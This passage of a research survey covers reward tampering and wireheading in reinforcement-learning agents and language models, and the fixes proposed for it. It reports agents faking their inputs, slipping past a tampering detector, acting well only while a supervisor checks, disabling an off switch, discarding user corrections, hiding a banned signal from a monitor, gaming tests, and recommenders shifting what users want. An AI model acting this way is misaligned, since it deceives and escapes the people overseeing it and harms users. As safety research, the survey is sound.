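That point comes when $p$ passes about 67% if $\bar r$ is 0.5, and about 91% if $\bar r$ is 0.9. Rewarding the agent well for honest work may therefore only delay the delusion, since exploration can keep raising $p$.

An agent that seeks a goal defined by its observations can make the box play the shortest sequence that counts as success. In Ring and Orseau's model, the value of reaching the goal halves with every step of delay. If the box needs three steps and the real task needs ten, the agent will use the box once $p$ exceeds $2^{-7}$, which is less than 1%. An agent rewarded for predicting its observations uses the box to feed itself a predictable sequence. Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box, because it learns little about the rest of the world from a program it wrote itself. Hibbard considers that agent too specialized to be a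 general solution.

The reinforcement learner can use the delusion box to fake its reward while leaving the rest of its observation accurate, so it can still plan. Ring and Orseau argue that, in one such set-up, the optimal agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to preserve its own code. Once every reward is 1, the agent can lose reward only if something replaces the code that controls the box. They also note that a Gödel machine, Schmidhuber's early version of current-RF optimization, would use the box too.

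Giving the reward function its own camera can strengthen the agent's motive to deceive it, even though a separate camera looks like a safeguard. According to Everitt and colleagues, an agent that shares its observations with the reward function loses useful information when it fakes them, which weakens its motive to do so. With separate cameras, the agent can fake the reward function's observations while keeping its own accurate.

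### Scoring beliefs instead of observations

Hibbard's remedy is to calculate reward from the agent's beliefs about the world. The agent learns a model $q$ of its environment from its history $h$ of actions and observations. The model gives a probability to each sequence of hidden states $z$ that could lie behind that history, and the utility is the average over those sequences:

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h,z).$$

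In the notation of Everitt and colleagues, the reward $R(O_t; \Theta)$, which depends on the observation $O_t$, becomes $R(B_t; \Theta)$. The *belief state* $B_t$ is the agent's summary of its history, which it uses to predict what comes next. Observations now affect the reward only by changing the agent's beliefs.

An agent that has just taped a picture of a diamond over its lens knows the picture is fake, so the new observation doesn't change its belief about the real diamond.

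| Plan | Score by the latest observation | Score by the agent's beliefs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Push the diamond into the goal area | 1 | 1 |
| Collect four fakes and go to the goal area | Up to 4 | 0 |

Hibbard shows that such an agent can even lose reward by faking its observations. In one example, the agent can directly observe a variable that is either true or false. The variable keeps its value for four time steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent gets a reward of 1 whenever it correctly guesses the next value. By watching the variable, it guesses correctly on three steps out of four and half the time on the other, so its average reward is $(1+1+1+\tfrac12)/4 = 0.875$. If it replaces its observations with fake ones, it loses track of the variable and averages 0.5.

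That loss arises because the variable changes unpredictably. Hibbard points out that in a deterministic environment, an agent with an accurate model can predict everything without looking, so it places no extra value on observing. It would gain nothing from fake observations, but it would also have no reason to keep its camera clear. He also acknowledges that he has two examples and no general proof.

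*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) uses a similar calculation for tasks represented as a set of stages, with rewards for moving between them. If noisy labels leave the agent unsure which stage it has reached, it receives an average of the possible rewards, weighted by its beliefs about the stage. This handles errors that the agent didn't cause, so it doesn't test whether an agent would corrupt its own sensors.

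### What the reward function has to understand

Belief-based reward works only if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly. A belief state might be a list of probabilities or the internal state of a neural network. If the reward function misinterprets some of these states, the agent can collect reward by entering them.

Designers also have to write the reward function before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard suggests writing a description, such as "1 when John Smith is healthy", and having the agent search its learned model for a match. If nothing matches, the agent fails or has to keep learning. The model must be accurate too. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard imagines mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer and shooting himself while trying to dry his hair. He regards this as a much simpler failure than wireheading.

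A description of the goal can also fit outcomes the designer didn't intend. Everitt and Hutter argue that some utility functions directly reward self-delusion, even though they depend on the state of the world. For example, if a function assigns high utility to the state "the camera shows a diamond", the agent can achieve that state by taping a picture of a diamond over the lens.

Training the reward function on examples may not prevent this. In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Abram Demski imagines teaching a system to build bridges. If it learns to recognize bridge-building from camera images, it can play itself a video of a bridge going up. Designers can add examples of such tricks, labelled as failures, but they can't foresee every trick. A classifier applied to the system's model of the world does better. It can reject a new trick because nobody is physically building a bridge.

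But people labelled the training examples, so "what people labelled as bridge-building" fits them at least as well as "bridge-building" does. More such examples can't distinguish the two definitions, because every example that people label as a success also satisfies the unintended one. Demski suggests asking people to judge imaginary cases, including worlds where nobody is labelling anything. The system would then have to explain its model in terms that people understand, which is itself a difficult problem.

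Belief-based reward also requires observations that sometimes reveal real progress on the task. An agent's beliefs can't contain more information than its past actions and observations provide. Tracking the diamond doesn't help a model trained to predict observations unless the diamond's position could affect something the agent might see later. The gridworld provides the required observations because the agent starts with a clear view and can restore it by trying to add a fifth fake. Designers can encourage the agent to keep checking by giving reward only when its history clearly shows that the task is complete.

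### When training changes the agent's model

Scoring beliefs creates a second kind of time-inconsistency, since the agent's preferred plan can change when its predictive model changes. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that is 90% confident that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2. One model represents this belief as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9). If the designers want state 1 and so set the reward equal to the first number, switching from the first model to the second cuts the reward for the same belief from 0.9 to 0.1. The agent now gets more reward for bringing about state 2, though neither the world nor the reward function has changed.

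Ordinary further training or the agent's own tampering could cause such a switch. An agent that plans for the change may have reason to preserve its current model, and could resist training that would make its predictions more accurate. It could also accept the new model and adjust the reward function to match. An agent that ignores the change when planning has no motive to do either, provided that the reward function is fixed, the model influences the world only through the agent's actions, and the agent doesn't expect to learn anything from its future models. But it will follow the misread reward until somebody notices.

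*Embedded Agency* uses the term *ontological crisis* for the broader problem of a goal that turns out to use different concepts from those that describe the real world. In the bridge example, Demski suggests retraining the classifier whenever the model changes, so that it still gives the right answers on the original examples. This would catch the swapped numbers, but the new classifier could still go wrong on cases the examples don't cover.

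*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) makes a similar check a condition of training. In small simulated worlds, a network learns to judge how its actions would affect other people, and a veto blocks harmful actions if a harmless one is available. When further training changes the network's internal representation, the system accepts the update only if it can still recover every required judgement by a set margin. Networks with this protection completed 270 test episodes of speaking to someone without using a harmful word. The worlds are small enough for Balogh to specify the required judgements in advance, and the guarantee doesn't extend to undeclared worlds. The system defines harm by what happens to the person, not by a report of it, but it still needs a sensor or another witness to reveal the person's condition. Balogh's tests of what happens when the mechanism's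 assumptions fail include trials with a falsified witness.

### Rewarding the whole history

A reward function can also depend on everything the agent has done and observed, instead of just its latest observation. Everitt and colleagues prove that if some deterministic policy reliably performs the task, there is a history-based reward function that avoids input tampering. Their proof uses a function that rewards the agent only as long as its history matches that policy, so the agent loses its reward if it tampers. In the gridworld with the camera, this function would reward the agent for taking one step up, one step to the right and then stopping.

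To write this function, the designers must already know which actions the agent should take, and programming those actions directly would usually be easier. Reinforcement learning is useful when designers can tell that a task is finished but want the agent to find an efficient way to do it. The proof doesn't show how to write a reward function that recognizes success and also resists false inputs.

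In principle, history-based rewards can capture every task that belief-based rewards can, because a belief state contains only information from the history. Beliefs are more convenient because they compress a long history into what the agent uses for planning. Everitt and colleagues leave open which kind would be easier to design or train, and suggest that the best reward functions may use both. History-based rewards don't generally stop an agent from replacing its reward function, because the old function can't lower the agent's reward once it has been replaced. Designers would still need to combine them with a method such as current-RF optimization.

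### The easy and hard problems of wireheading

Demski divides wireheading into an easy and a hard problem. In the easy problem, an agent predicts the output of a reward system and takes control of that system to increase the output. The agent loses this motive if it evaluates plans with its current reward system. In the hard problem, the goal depends on something like a person's approval. The designers have to define "how much the human likes the plan", and the agent can usually manipulate whatever measure they choose.

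In an online discussion of the DeepMind work, a reader brought up Demski's distinction, and Everitt replied that the easy problem corresponds to reward-function tampering and the hard one to feedback tampering. He added that input tampering didn't fit into the distinction. He also equated current-RF optimization with the observation-utility agents that Dewey described. The 2021 version of the DeepMind paper counts feedback tampering as a kind of reward-function tampering, so that term now covers both of Demski's problems.

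Demski agreed in another discussion that the delusion box belongs to neither problem, but thought it had an easy and a hard version. In the easy version, the agent's model represents the box correctly, and belief-based reward solves the problem. The hard version arises because no model of the real world is perfect, so the agent may find a delusion that its model wrongly represents as success, and belief-based reward would then reward the agent for it.

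### Accurate beliefs and the wrong goal

Even if all these remedies work, the agent may be pursuing the wrong reward, in which case preventing the delusion can make the outcome worse. Suppose the camera gridworld has two rocks, and the reward function mistakenly gives +1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. An agent rewarded for its observations covers its view with fake rocks and leaves the real ones in place, which scores 0 on the intended reward function. An agent rewarded for its beliefs gains nothing from fakes, so it pushes both real rocks into the goal area and scores −2 on that function.

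Everitt and colleagues accept that their designs remove motives for tampering but leave open how to specify a good reward function. For example, a current-RF agent pursues rocks as long as its current reward function favours them.

A counterfactual agent makes the same mistake if nobody would have corrected the function under its default policy. More evidence doesn't help, because the better the agent understands its user, the more certain it becomes that nobody would have made the correction.

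## Can these designs be built into learning algorithms, and what have tests shown?

Both designs are easiest to build into an agent that plans. A planner predicts what would happen under each plan, so its designers can choose which reward function scores the predicted states. Many reinforcement-learning systems instead try actions, receive rewards and make the rewarded actions more likely, without scoring predicted states at all.

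Such a learner can learn to tamper by accident, without understanding what it did. The current-RF cleaning robot declined to install the "always 10" reward function because it foresaw a dirty floor. A learner that happens to install it receives 10, compared with 6 for cleaning, so training makes it more likely to install it again.

### Relabelling past experience

Many learners store past experience in entries that each record a state, an action, the reward received and the next state. Designers can bring such a learner closer to current-RF optimization by replacing each recorded reward with the score that the current reward function gives to the same event. The robot's entry for installing "always 10" then has a reward of 0, so training no longer favours that action.

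This requires a reward function that designers can run on old records. If they have only the rewards that the agent received, they must train a model to predict those rewards. But if the model keeps learning from new rewards, it will learn that tampering gives a reward of 10, and the relabelled entries will reflect that too.

In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026), Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski trained a reward model on early experience that contained no reward hacking, froze it, and let the agent continue learning from the frozen model's scores. In five of seven simulated tasks, the agent did as well as one trained on the true reward.

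Training with a frozen reward model failed badly in a gridworld where the shortest path crosses a forbidden cell. The agent is penalized for crossing only when a supervisor is present, although the designers object either way. The supervisor was always present during early training and only half the time afterwards. Nine of the ten training runs with the frozen model did worse than the worst run with the true reward. In one run of another task, a simulated walking robot exploited errors in the frozen model, and its predicted reward rose far above anything achievable while its real performance collapsed. People also can't correct the model once it is frozen.

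Relabelling doesn't settle how a learner will treat changes to its own later behaviour. Take the robot that has to clean twice but installs "always 10" during the first cleaning and then stops. The present reward function relabels these two steps as 6 and 0. Two standard algorithms draw different conclusions about the first step:

- *Q-learning* adds the value of the best action available at the next step, which is to clean again. It gets 6 + 6 = 12, provided it has learned that cleaning is still possible after the installation.
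- *SARSA* adds the value of the action that the agent really took next. It gets 6 + 0 = 6.

Cleaning twice without installing anything is worth 12, so the Q-learner is indifferent to the installation, like a TI-ignoring planner, while the SARSA learner avoids it, like a TI-considering one. Everitt and colleagues suggest that, in general, Q-learning may be naturally TI-ignoring and some variants of SARSA naturally TI-considering.

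### When people override the agent's actions

Part of the support for that suggestion comes from Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*. They added one element to the usual formalism, the probability

$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$$

that the system carries out action $a$ in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. This can represent an off switch, a safety filter or a damaged motor. Because it depends on the whole policy, it can also represent a supervisor who inspects the agent before letting it act.

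Q-learning moves its estimate for an action towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

where $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The maximum covers every action the agent might choose, and $P_A$ doesn't appear. Langlois and Everitt proved that if the learner keeps trying every action in every state, it converges on the policy that would be best if nobody ever intervened.

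SARSA can take two forms when an agent's actions can be overridden. *Virtual SARSA* draws the next action in its update from the agent's own policy, even if somebody overrode that policy, and like Q-learning it ignores interventions. *Empirical SARSA* uses the action the system carried out. If it converges, it accounts for future overrides but not for an override of the present action. *Evolution strategies*, which try out whole policies and favour those with the highest total reward, account for both.

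Langlois and Everitt tested the four algorithms on a task with imperfect oversight. The agent chooses between a simulation and the real world, and 10% of the time it gets the opposite of its choice. In the simulation, doing the task properly earns 0 and exploiting a flaw in the reward function earns 1. In the real world, these earn 2 and 3. Before the agent acts in the real world, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If it would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the episode and the agent loses 3.

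All 100 training runs of each algorithm produced the same policy. The average rewards below follow from the rules of the task.

| Algorithm | Chooses | In the simulation | In the real world | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learning and Virtual SARSA | Real world | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical SARSA | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Real world | Behaves properly | Exploits | 2.7 |

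An agent that chose the real world and always behaved properly would average a reward of 1.8. Evolution strategies achieved a higher average by producing an agent that behaves well when the supervisor is checking and cheats otherwise. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual SARSA are preferable to the other two algorithms despite their low rewards, because they make the flaw in the reward function obvious to the overseer.

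Ignoring interventions has drawbacks too. In one gridworld, the agent could disable its off switch, and in another it could drink whisky that made many of its later moves random. Q-learning and Virtual SARSA left the off switch alone but drank the whisky, while Empirical SARSA and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. Designers can make an agent avoid both mistakes only if they can choose which kinds of interference the algorithm treats as overrides and which as ordinary consequences of its actions.

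These tests support the comparison with TI-ignoring and TI-considering agents only indirectly, because people or accidents changed the agent's actions but never its reward function.

### Asking about an action the agent did not take

In 2020, DeepMind researchers tried changing how a learner collects its feedback. They worked in REALab, a simulated 3D world where the agent reads its feedback, a numerical score, from the distance between two blocks. The agent can change the score by pushing or throwing the blocks.

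In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained agents using *approval*, a score for how good an action is given its long-term effects. Such an agent can choose the action with the highest score without adding up later rewards.

Approval alone doesn't stop tampering, because an action can still corrupt the score it is about to receive. Uesato and colleagues therefore had the agent draw two actions independently from its policy at each step. The agent carries out one and asks for approval of the other, the *query*. Training then adjusts only the probability of the query.

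Suppose an agent is equally likely to work or to tamper. The true approval is 1 for working and 0 for tampering, but tampering adds 10 to the next score the agent receives.

| Feedback on | Average score for working | Average score for tampering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The action taken | 1 | 0 + 10 = 10 |
| A separate query | 1 + 5 = 6 | 0 + 5 = 5 |

With a separate query, the agent tampers half the time no matter which action it asks about, so both scores rise by an average of 5 and working still scores 1 higher.

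The general argument is short. Write $\delta(s,k)$ for the true approval of query $k$, and $c$ for the amount that the action taken adds to the score. The average update is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k) + c)\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big].$$

The second term splits into a product because the agent draws the two actions independently. The last factor is zero because a policy's probabilities add to 1. The corruption therefore has no effect on the average update. Uesato and colleagues compare this with counterfactual oracles, which also keep the outputs that affect people separate from the outputs used for training.

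The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the score of every query. An action that raises only its own approval would break this assumption. For example, an assistant might persuade its user that persuasion is good. Uesato and colleagues think the assumption is too strong for many real settings.

In the main test, small apples were worth 1 each, and a large apple behind a locked door was worth 10. An episode counted as tampering if the score on the blocks ever differed from the true score by more than 10. Some agents used Q-learning and others used *policy gradients*, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly.

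| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard learner | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard learner with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
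| Learner whose reward bypassed the blocks | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent had nothing to gain by tampering, so its 6% rate roughly indicates how often an agent disturbs the blocks by accident. Using approval produced most of the improvement, and decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering.

The penalty did not prevent tampering. When Uesato and colleagues tried the tampering detector on a separate agent, it caught every case. But an agent trained against the detector learned to move both blocks a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

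These results depend on very good feedback. The approval scores came from a network that had already learned the task from the true rewards, and training took about 100 million steps. The experiment shows that a learner can avoid tampering with good feedback, but people would struggle to provide such feedback, especially for actions the agent never takes. *REALab* (2020), the paper that introduced the platform, also notes that the blocks are less involved in the agent's task than people are in real life, which makes tampering less likely.

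### Checking an experience before learning from it

The main method of Opryshko and colleagues, modification-considering value learning (MCVL), is a closer relative of current-RF optimization. It treats every new experience as a possible change to the agent's values and checks suspicious ones before the agent learns from them:

1. The agent acts and compares the reward it receives with the prediction of its reward model. If they are close, it learns from the experience as usual.
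2. If they differ, it makes two temporary copies of itself. One trains further on the stored experience alone, and the other also trains on the new experience.
3. The agent simulates how both copies would behave and scores them by its present estimates.
4. It keeps the new experience only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other. Otherwise, it discards the experience and restarts the episode.

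The score in step 3 for a simulated run of $n$ steps is

$$\hat r_0 + \gamma \hat r_1 + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} \hat r_{n-1} + \gamma^n \hat q.$$

Each $\hat r_t$ is the reward model's prediction for one simulated step, and $\hat q$ is the agent's estimate of the reward after the last simulated step. The reward model and the estimates stay fixed during the comparison.

In one version of the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, a switch raises the observed reward for a rock from −1 to +10. A copy of the agent that trains on this reward learns to push rocks. The copy scores worse under the current reward model, which still assigns −1 to each rock, so the agent discards the experience.

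The copies need enough training for the new experience to change their behaviour. Opryshko and colleagues gave them 5,000 updates in the standard gridworld settings. Comparing the agent before and after a single update didn't reliably prevent cheating, because one update barely changes the policy. By the time the policy does change, the agent already estimates that cheating is better.

If the estimates are always within $\epsilon$ of the true value, MCVL provably rejects any experience that would lower true performance by more than $2\epsilon$ and never rejects one that would raise it by more than $2\epsilon$, but nothing guarantees that $\epsilon$ is small.

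The tests covered four gridworlds and three simulated robots, with ten training runs for each. One of the robots, an arm meant to reach for a target, could earn a bonus of 50 by holding its tip in a small hidden region for 15 steps. The ordinary learners cheated, while MCVL eventually performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward in all seven tasks. On the robot tasks, it also did much better than an agent that stopped learning after the initial training, so it didn't avoid cheating just by no longer learning.

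The checks made training on the robot tasks take 1.8 to 4.2 times longer. The largest increase was for a simulated running robot, from 65 minutes to 272. MCVL also needs early experience without cheating, which Opryshko and colleagues obtained in the gridworlds by removing the opportunity to cheat. Without this experience, MCVL did no better than an ordinary learner.

The simulations in step 3 were unusually accurate because the main tests used the true rules of each environment. A learned model also worked in the one gridworld where it was tried. In another gridworld, a bucket makes every tomato look watered, and MCVL resisted the illusion only when it had a model that tracked the real tomatoes. Belief-based reward also needs such a model.

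MCVL resembles a TI-considering agent, since it predicts how learning would change its later behaviour and judges the result by its present values. It should therefore resist good corrections as well as bad ones. If it had been rewarded early on for fetching rocks, and a user then corrected the reward to favour diamonds, one copy of the agent would be trained on the new reward and learn to fetch diamonds. The agent would give that copy a low score under its present estimates and discard the correction. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that poor initial estimates can entrench bad preferences, but none of their seven tasks includes a user who corrects a wrong reward function.

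*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) measured whether agents accept updates to their goals. In a gridworld where agents collect fruit, a standard learner accepted 5% of updates, while an agent whose goal had been transformed to accept them accepted 98%. Simply rewarding agents for accepting updates was less reliable. A small reward left acceptance at about 5%, while a large one raised it to 88%, or to 74% when there was less fruit.

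### Rewarding one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, take a different route to a similar end. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an early action credit for rewards that arrive later. MONA gives each action credit only for

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a),$$

its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be later on. Changing how a later step is scored therefore earns the agent nothing at the earlier step. It can still gain by misleading the overseer about the present action, or by cheating within a single step.

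Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same feedback for both.

- *Coding.* Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but trivial. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA model had a lower measured reward and wrote better programs.
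- *Loans.* The same model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then make a decision based only on the rewritten version. The data were constructed so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through its tone, which a monitor failed to notice. The MONA model didn't use nationality.
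- *A camera.* In a gridworld, an agent earned 1 for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it saw this happen. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box so that it could push in both. The MONA agent pushed in one.

The cheating returned when Farquhar and colleagues changed the source of the approval. In one version of the loan task, they based approval on what happened when a frozen copy of the model made the final decision, and the model being trained learned to hint at nationality to the frozen copy. The researchers conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan looks good to the overseer, not on its observed results.

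That restriction limits what the agent can learn. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a mistake and later recognized as brilliant. A MONA agent would be unlikely to learn such a move, because its overseer wouldn't have approved of it in advance.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) also used the camera task, in an early test of approval that a system learns from data. It found no cheating, but the agents became much worse at the task. These were small pilot runs of at most 3,072 training steps, so the drop in performance may be partly due to too little training.

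### Language models that exploit their own scoring

The ordinary training runs in the MONA experiments show that a language model can learn to exploit its own scoring. Farquhar and colleagues designed the tasks to make this possible, so the runs don't measure how often it happens in practice. The researchers also told the coding model to act as a bad programmer, so that training had room to improve it.

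Other evidence comes from less artificial settings. Opryshko and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2024 report on its o1 model and a 2025 paper by MacDiarmid and colleagues on production training as evidence that reward hacking affects language models. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) refers to several reports of agents that disabled checks in code, leaked the right answers or falsified intermediate results. It says the danger grows when agents can rewrite their own *harness*, the software that surrounds the model, because later versions inherit the changes. One act of tampering can therefore persist, and later tampering can build on it.

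No frontier developer is publicly known to train its models with counterfactual reward learning or current-RF optimization. Even Farquhar and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, advise against using MONA for today's systems, for which they think better monitoring is enough. They also warn against using a monitor's verdicts as a reward in ordinary training, since the loan model shows that this can teach a system to hide what it is doing.

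### Does a trained network pursue reward at all?

The case for both fixes assumes that an agent tries to maximize its reward. Alex Turner disputed this assumption in a 2022 forum post, *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argued that reward changes a network by strengthening whatever led to the rewarded action, and that the trained network needn't have reward as a goal. A robot rewarded for cleaning might come to value clean floors, or just acquire a habit of moving towards dirt. In either case, it would have no particular reason to install "always 10".

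Some of the experiments support him. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) trained language models to decide when to give up on a familiar action that had stopped working. Where switching was rare in the models' original training data, reinforcement learning made it rarer, even though switching was the right choice. By the same logic, reinforcement learning should not reinforce tampering that a model never tries. In the robot-arm task, the ordinary learner found the hidden bonus only after the target happened to lie in the hidden region.

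In one run of the loan task in the MONA experiments, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so the model earned more reward for mentioning nationality openly. It still only hinted at nationality, probably because it tended not to mention nationality openly even before this training.

But a learner can become a tamperer without wanting reward. If it tampers by chance and training reinforces the action, it will tamper more often whatever it values. The standard learner in REALab came to tamper in 78% of episodes. Uesato and colleagues likewise define incentives by the direction in which an algorithm pushes a policy, without assuming anything about what the resulting agent wants.

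How far Turner's objection applies also depends on the algorithm. Langlois and Everitt found that Q-learning can settle on a policy that reliably earns a low reward, while evolution strategies learned the deceptive policy that earned the most. The objection doesn't apply to a planner that explicitly scores its options with a reward function, because it does pursue reward in the relevant sense.

Turner's point also applies to the fixes. If ordinary training doesn't reliably produce a network that pursues reward, training on counterfactual or current-RF scores may not produce one that pursues those scores either. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA has a similar limit. It removes the reward for cheating over several steps, but a model may still cheat if it has picked up the tendency elsewhere.

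## Which preferences should count when an agent's actions change what people want?

Suppose training produces an agent that pursues exactly the score its designers chose, and that score represents what a person wants. The designers still have to decide which of the person's preferences to use, because preferences change and the agent's actions may change them. A current-RF agent uses the preferences people have now, while a counterfactual agent uses the preferences they would have had under the default policy.

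An invented example shows that the choice of which preferences count can change which plan is best. An assistant is planning a woman's free evenings. Plan A keeps them quiet, and plan B signs her up for a choir. She now values A at 6 and B at 2. If she joins the choir, she will come to value B at 9, and if she stays at home, she will still value A at 6. Under the default policy, the assistant makes no suggestions, and her friends' stories would lead her to value A at 5 and B at 7.

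| Preferences used to score the plans | Plan A | Plan B | Plan chosen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The ones she has now | 6 | 2 | A |
| The ones each plan would produce | 6 | 9 | B |
| The ones she would have had under the default policy | 5 | 7 | B |

Scoring each plan by the preferences it produces rewards the assistant for changing her. Default-policy preferences also favour the choir, but nothing the assistant does can alter the 5 or the 7 behind that result. The two rules give different results for a third plan, in which the assistant would get her hooked on slot machines. She values them at −5 now, would still have valued them at −5 under the default policy, and would value them at 20 once hooked. The assistant would choose this plan only if it scored plans by the preferences they produce.

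Neither of the other rules is obviously right. An agent that goes by her present preferences keeps her from something she would have come to enjoy without any help, while one that goes by the default policy overrules what she wants today in favour of a wish she doesn't yet have.

### Eight ways to score a changing person

Carroll and colleagues, whose example of Bob and the conspiracy content showed what can go wrong with rewarding each moment by the tastes of that moment, compared eight such rules. Their model is a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*. It replaces the usual single reward function with a family of them, $R_\theta$, one for each *cognitive state* $\theta$ a person might be in. A cognitive state covers anything that affects the person's evaluations, including beliefs and emotions. The transition function

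$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

gives the probabilities for the next state of the world and the next state of the person together, so the agent's action can affect both.

A problem is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is optimal according to every cognitive state the person could reach. Bob's case is ambiguous because he would initially want no conspiracy content but would want nothing else if he became a conspiracy theorist. The designers then have to choose which cognitive state's preferences to use when scoring each step. They can't derive that choice from the mathematics because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, the same numbers can describe a situation in which the influence looks desirable.

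In the table, an episode has $H$ steps, and "inaction" is a policy of doing nothing.

| Objective | What scores the step at time $t$ | Main fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time reward | The person's state at that time, $\theta_t$ | Rewards moving people into states that give higher scores |
| Final reward | The person's last state, $\theta_H$ | Ignores any earlier objection to the influence |
| Initial reward | The person's first state, $\theta_0$ | Can lock in early preferences |
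| Natural-shifts reward | The states that inaction would have led to | Gives up on helping people improve on that course |
| Constrained real-time reward | $\theta_t$, but the policy must leave the person's development as it would be under inaction | Often allows nothing except inaction |
| Myopic reward | $\theta_t$, looking only one step ahead | Less capable, and can still influence people |
| Privileged reward | One state, $\theta^*$, that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose it |
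| ParetoUD | Every reachable state must rate the policy at least as highly as inaction | Often allows nothing except inaction |

Carroll and colleagues classify current-RF optimization as an initial-reward objective. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system starts, the optimal policy keeps him one and converts him back if he recovers by chance. Retraining the system on his latest opinions may not help, since by then he asks for more of the same.

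An assistant that optimizes initial reward can also push people away from the preferences it serves. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that scores everything by his first preferences encourages him to become a poet and then keeps him at it, even though each step scores −10 by his new preferences. A current-RF agent would also make him a poet, but it would at least start planning by his new preferences once he had them.

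Natural-shifts reward has nearly the same form as counterfactual reward learning with inaction as the default policy, and it has the same problem in Derek's case. He would have kept his ambition if left alone, so the assistant again talks him into poetry.

Shortening the horizon does not always fix the problems with real-time reward. Carroll and colleagues prove that in a simple class of problems, with two cognitive states and no way back from the second, influence is always optimal over a long enough horizon if the average reward after it exceeds the best average without it. But some influence raises reward immediately. Clickbait gets a click today and reduces the user's trust later, so a recommender that looks one step ahead chooses it, while one that looks further ahead may not. Final reward is worse, because in Bob's case it favours manipulation even over a single step. Carroll and colleagues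 compare this to the usual training of language models on human ratings, where people judge a response after reading it and the model may learn to flatter them.

ParetoUD is their own proposal, and the letters UD stand for "unambiguously desirable". A policy $\pi$ qualifies if

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every reachable } \theta,$$

where $EU_\theta$ is the expected total reward as judged from state $\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is inaction. Among the qualifying policies, the agent picks one that no other improves on for some states without making it worse for others. Influence is allowed, as it has to be for a tutor or a therapist, provided that no version of the person would rather the system had done nothing. With Bob, that leaves only doing nothing. Each of the other seven objectives can produce a policy that some version of the person rates below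 inaction.

These examples are tiny, and they prove only that each objective can fail. They also assume that designers fully know how people's preferences change, which real designers would not. This assumption strengthens the argument, because the difficulty remains even when the preferences don't have to be learned. However, people in the model can't directly express a preference about which changes to undergo, and letting them do so might help.

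### Measuring shifts against a random recommender

Two years earlier, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) had tried to put a default-policy comparison into practice in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. Their baseline was a recommender that shows items at random, as a stand-in for having no recommender. They called the changes in users' preferences under this baseline *natural preference shifts*, and treated them as safe without claiming they were good.

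The method needs a model of how users change. Carroll and colleagues trained a neural network on records of what earlier recommenders had offered and what users had chosen. Preferences don't appear in such records, so the network infers them, using an assumed rule for how preferences lead to choices. It can then simulate the same users with a recommender that nobody has deployed. A new recommender, $\pi$, trains on these simulated users to maximize the sum of three scores for the items they choose:

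$$\hat r(u_t^{\pi}) + \hat r(u_0) + \hat r(u_t^{\text{random}}).$$

The first term evaluates the items using the preferences the user has developed with $\pi$, the second using the user's initial preferences, and the third using the preferences the user would have developed with random recommendations. A recommender that gets clicks by changing its users' preferences scores well on the first term and badly on the other two.

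Carroll and colleagues tested this on artificial users, whose real preferences they could look up. They set the users up to choose more predictably in some regions of taste than in others, which gave a recommender something to gain by moving them. These are the scores for recommenders that trained directly on the artificial users:

| Recommender | By developed preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences under random recommendations |
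| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short-sighted, first term only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon, first term only | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, all three terms | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
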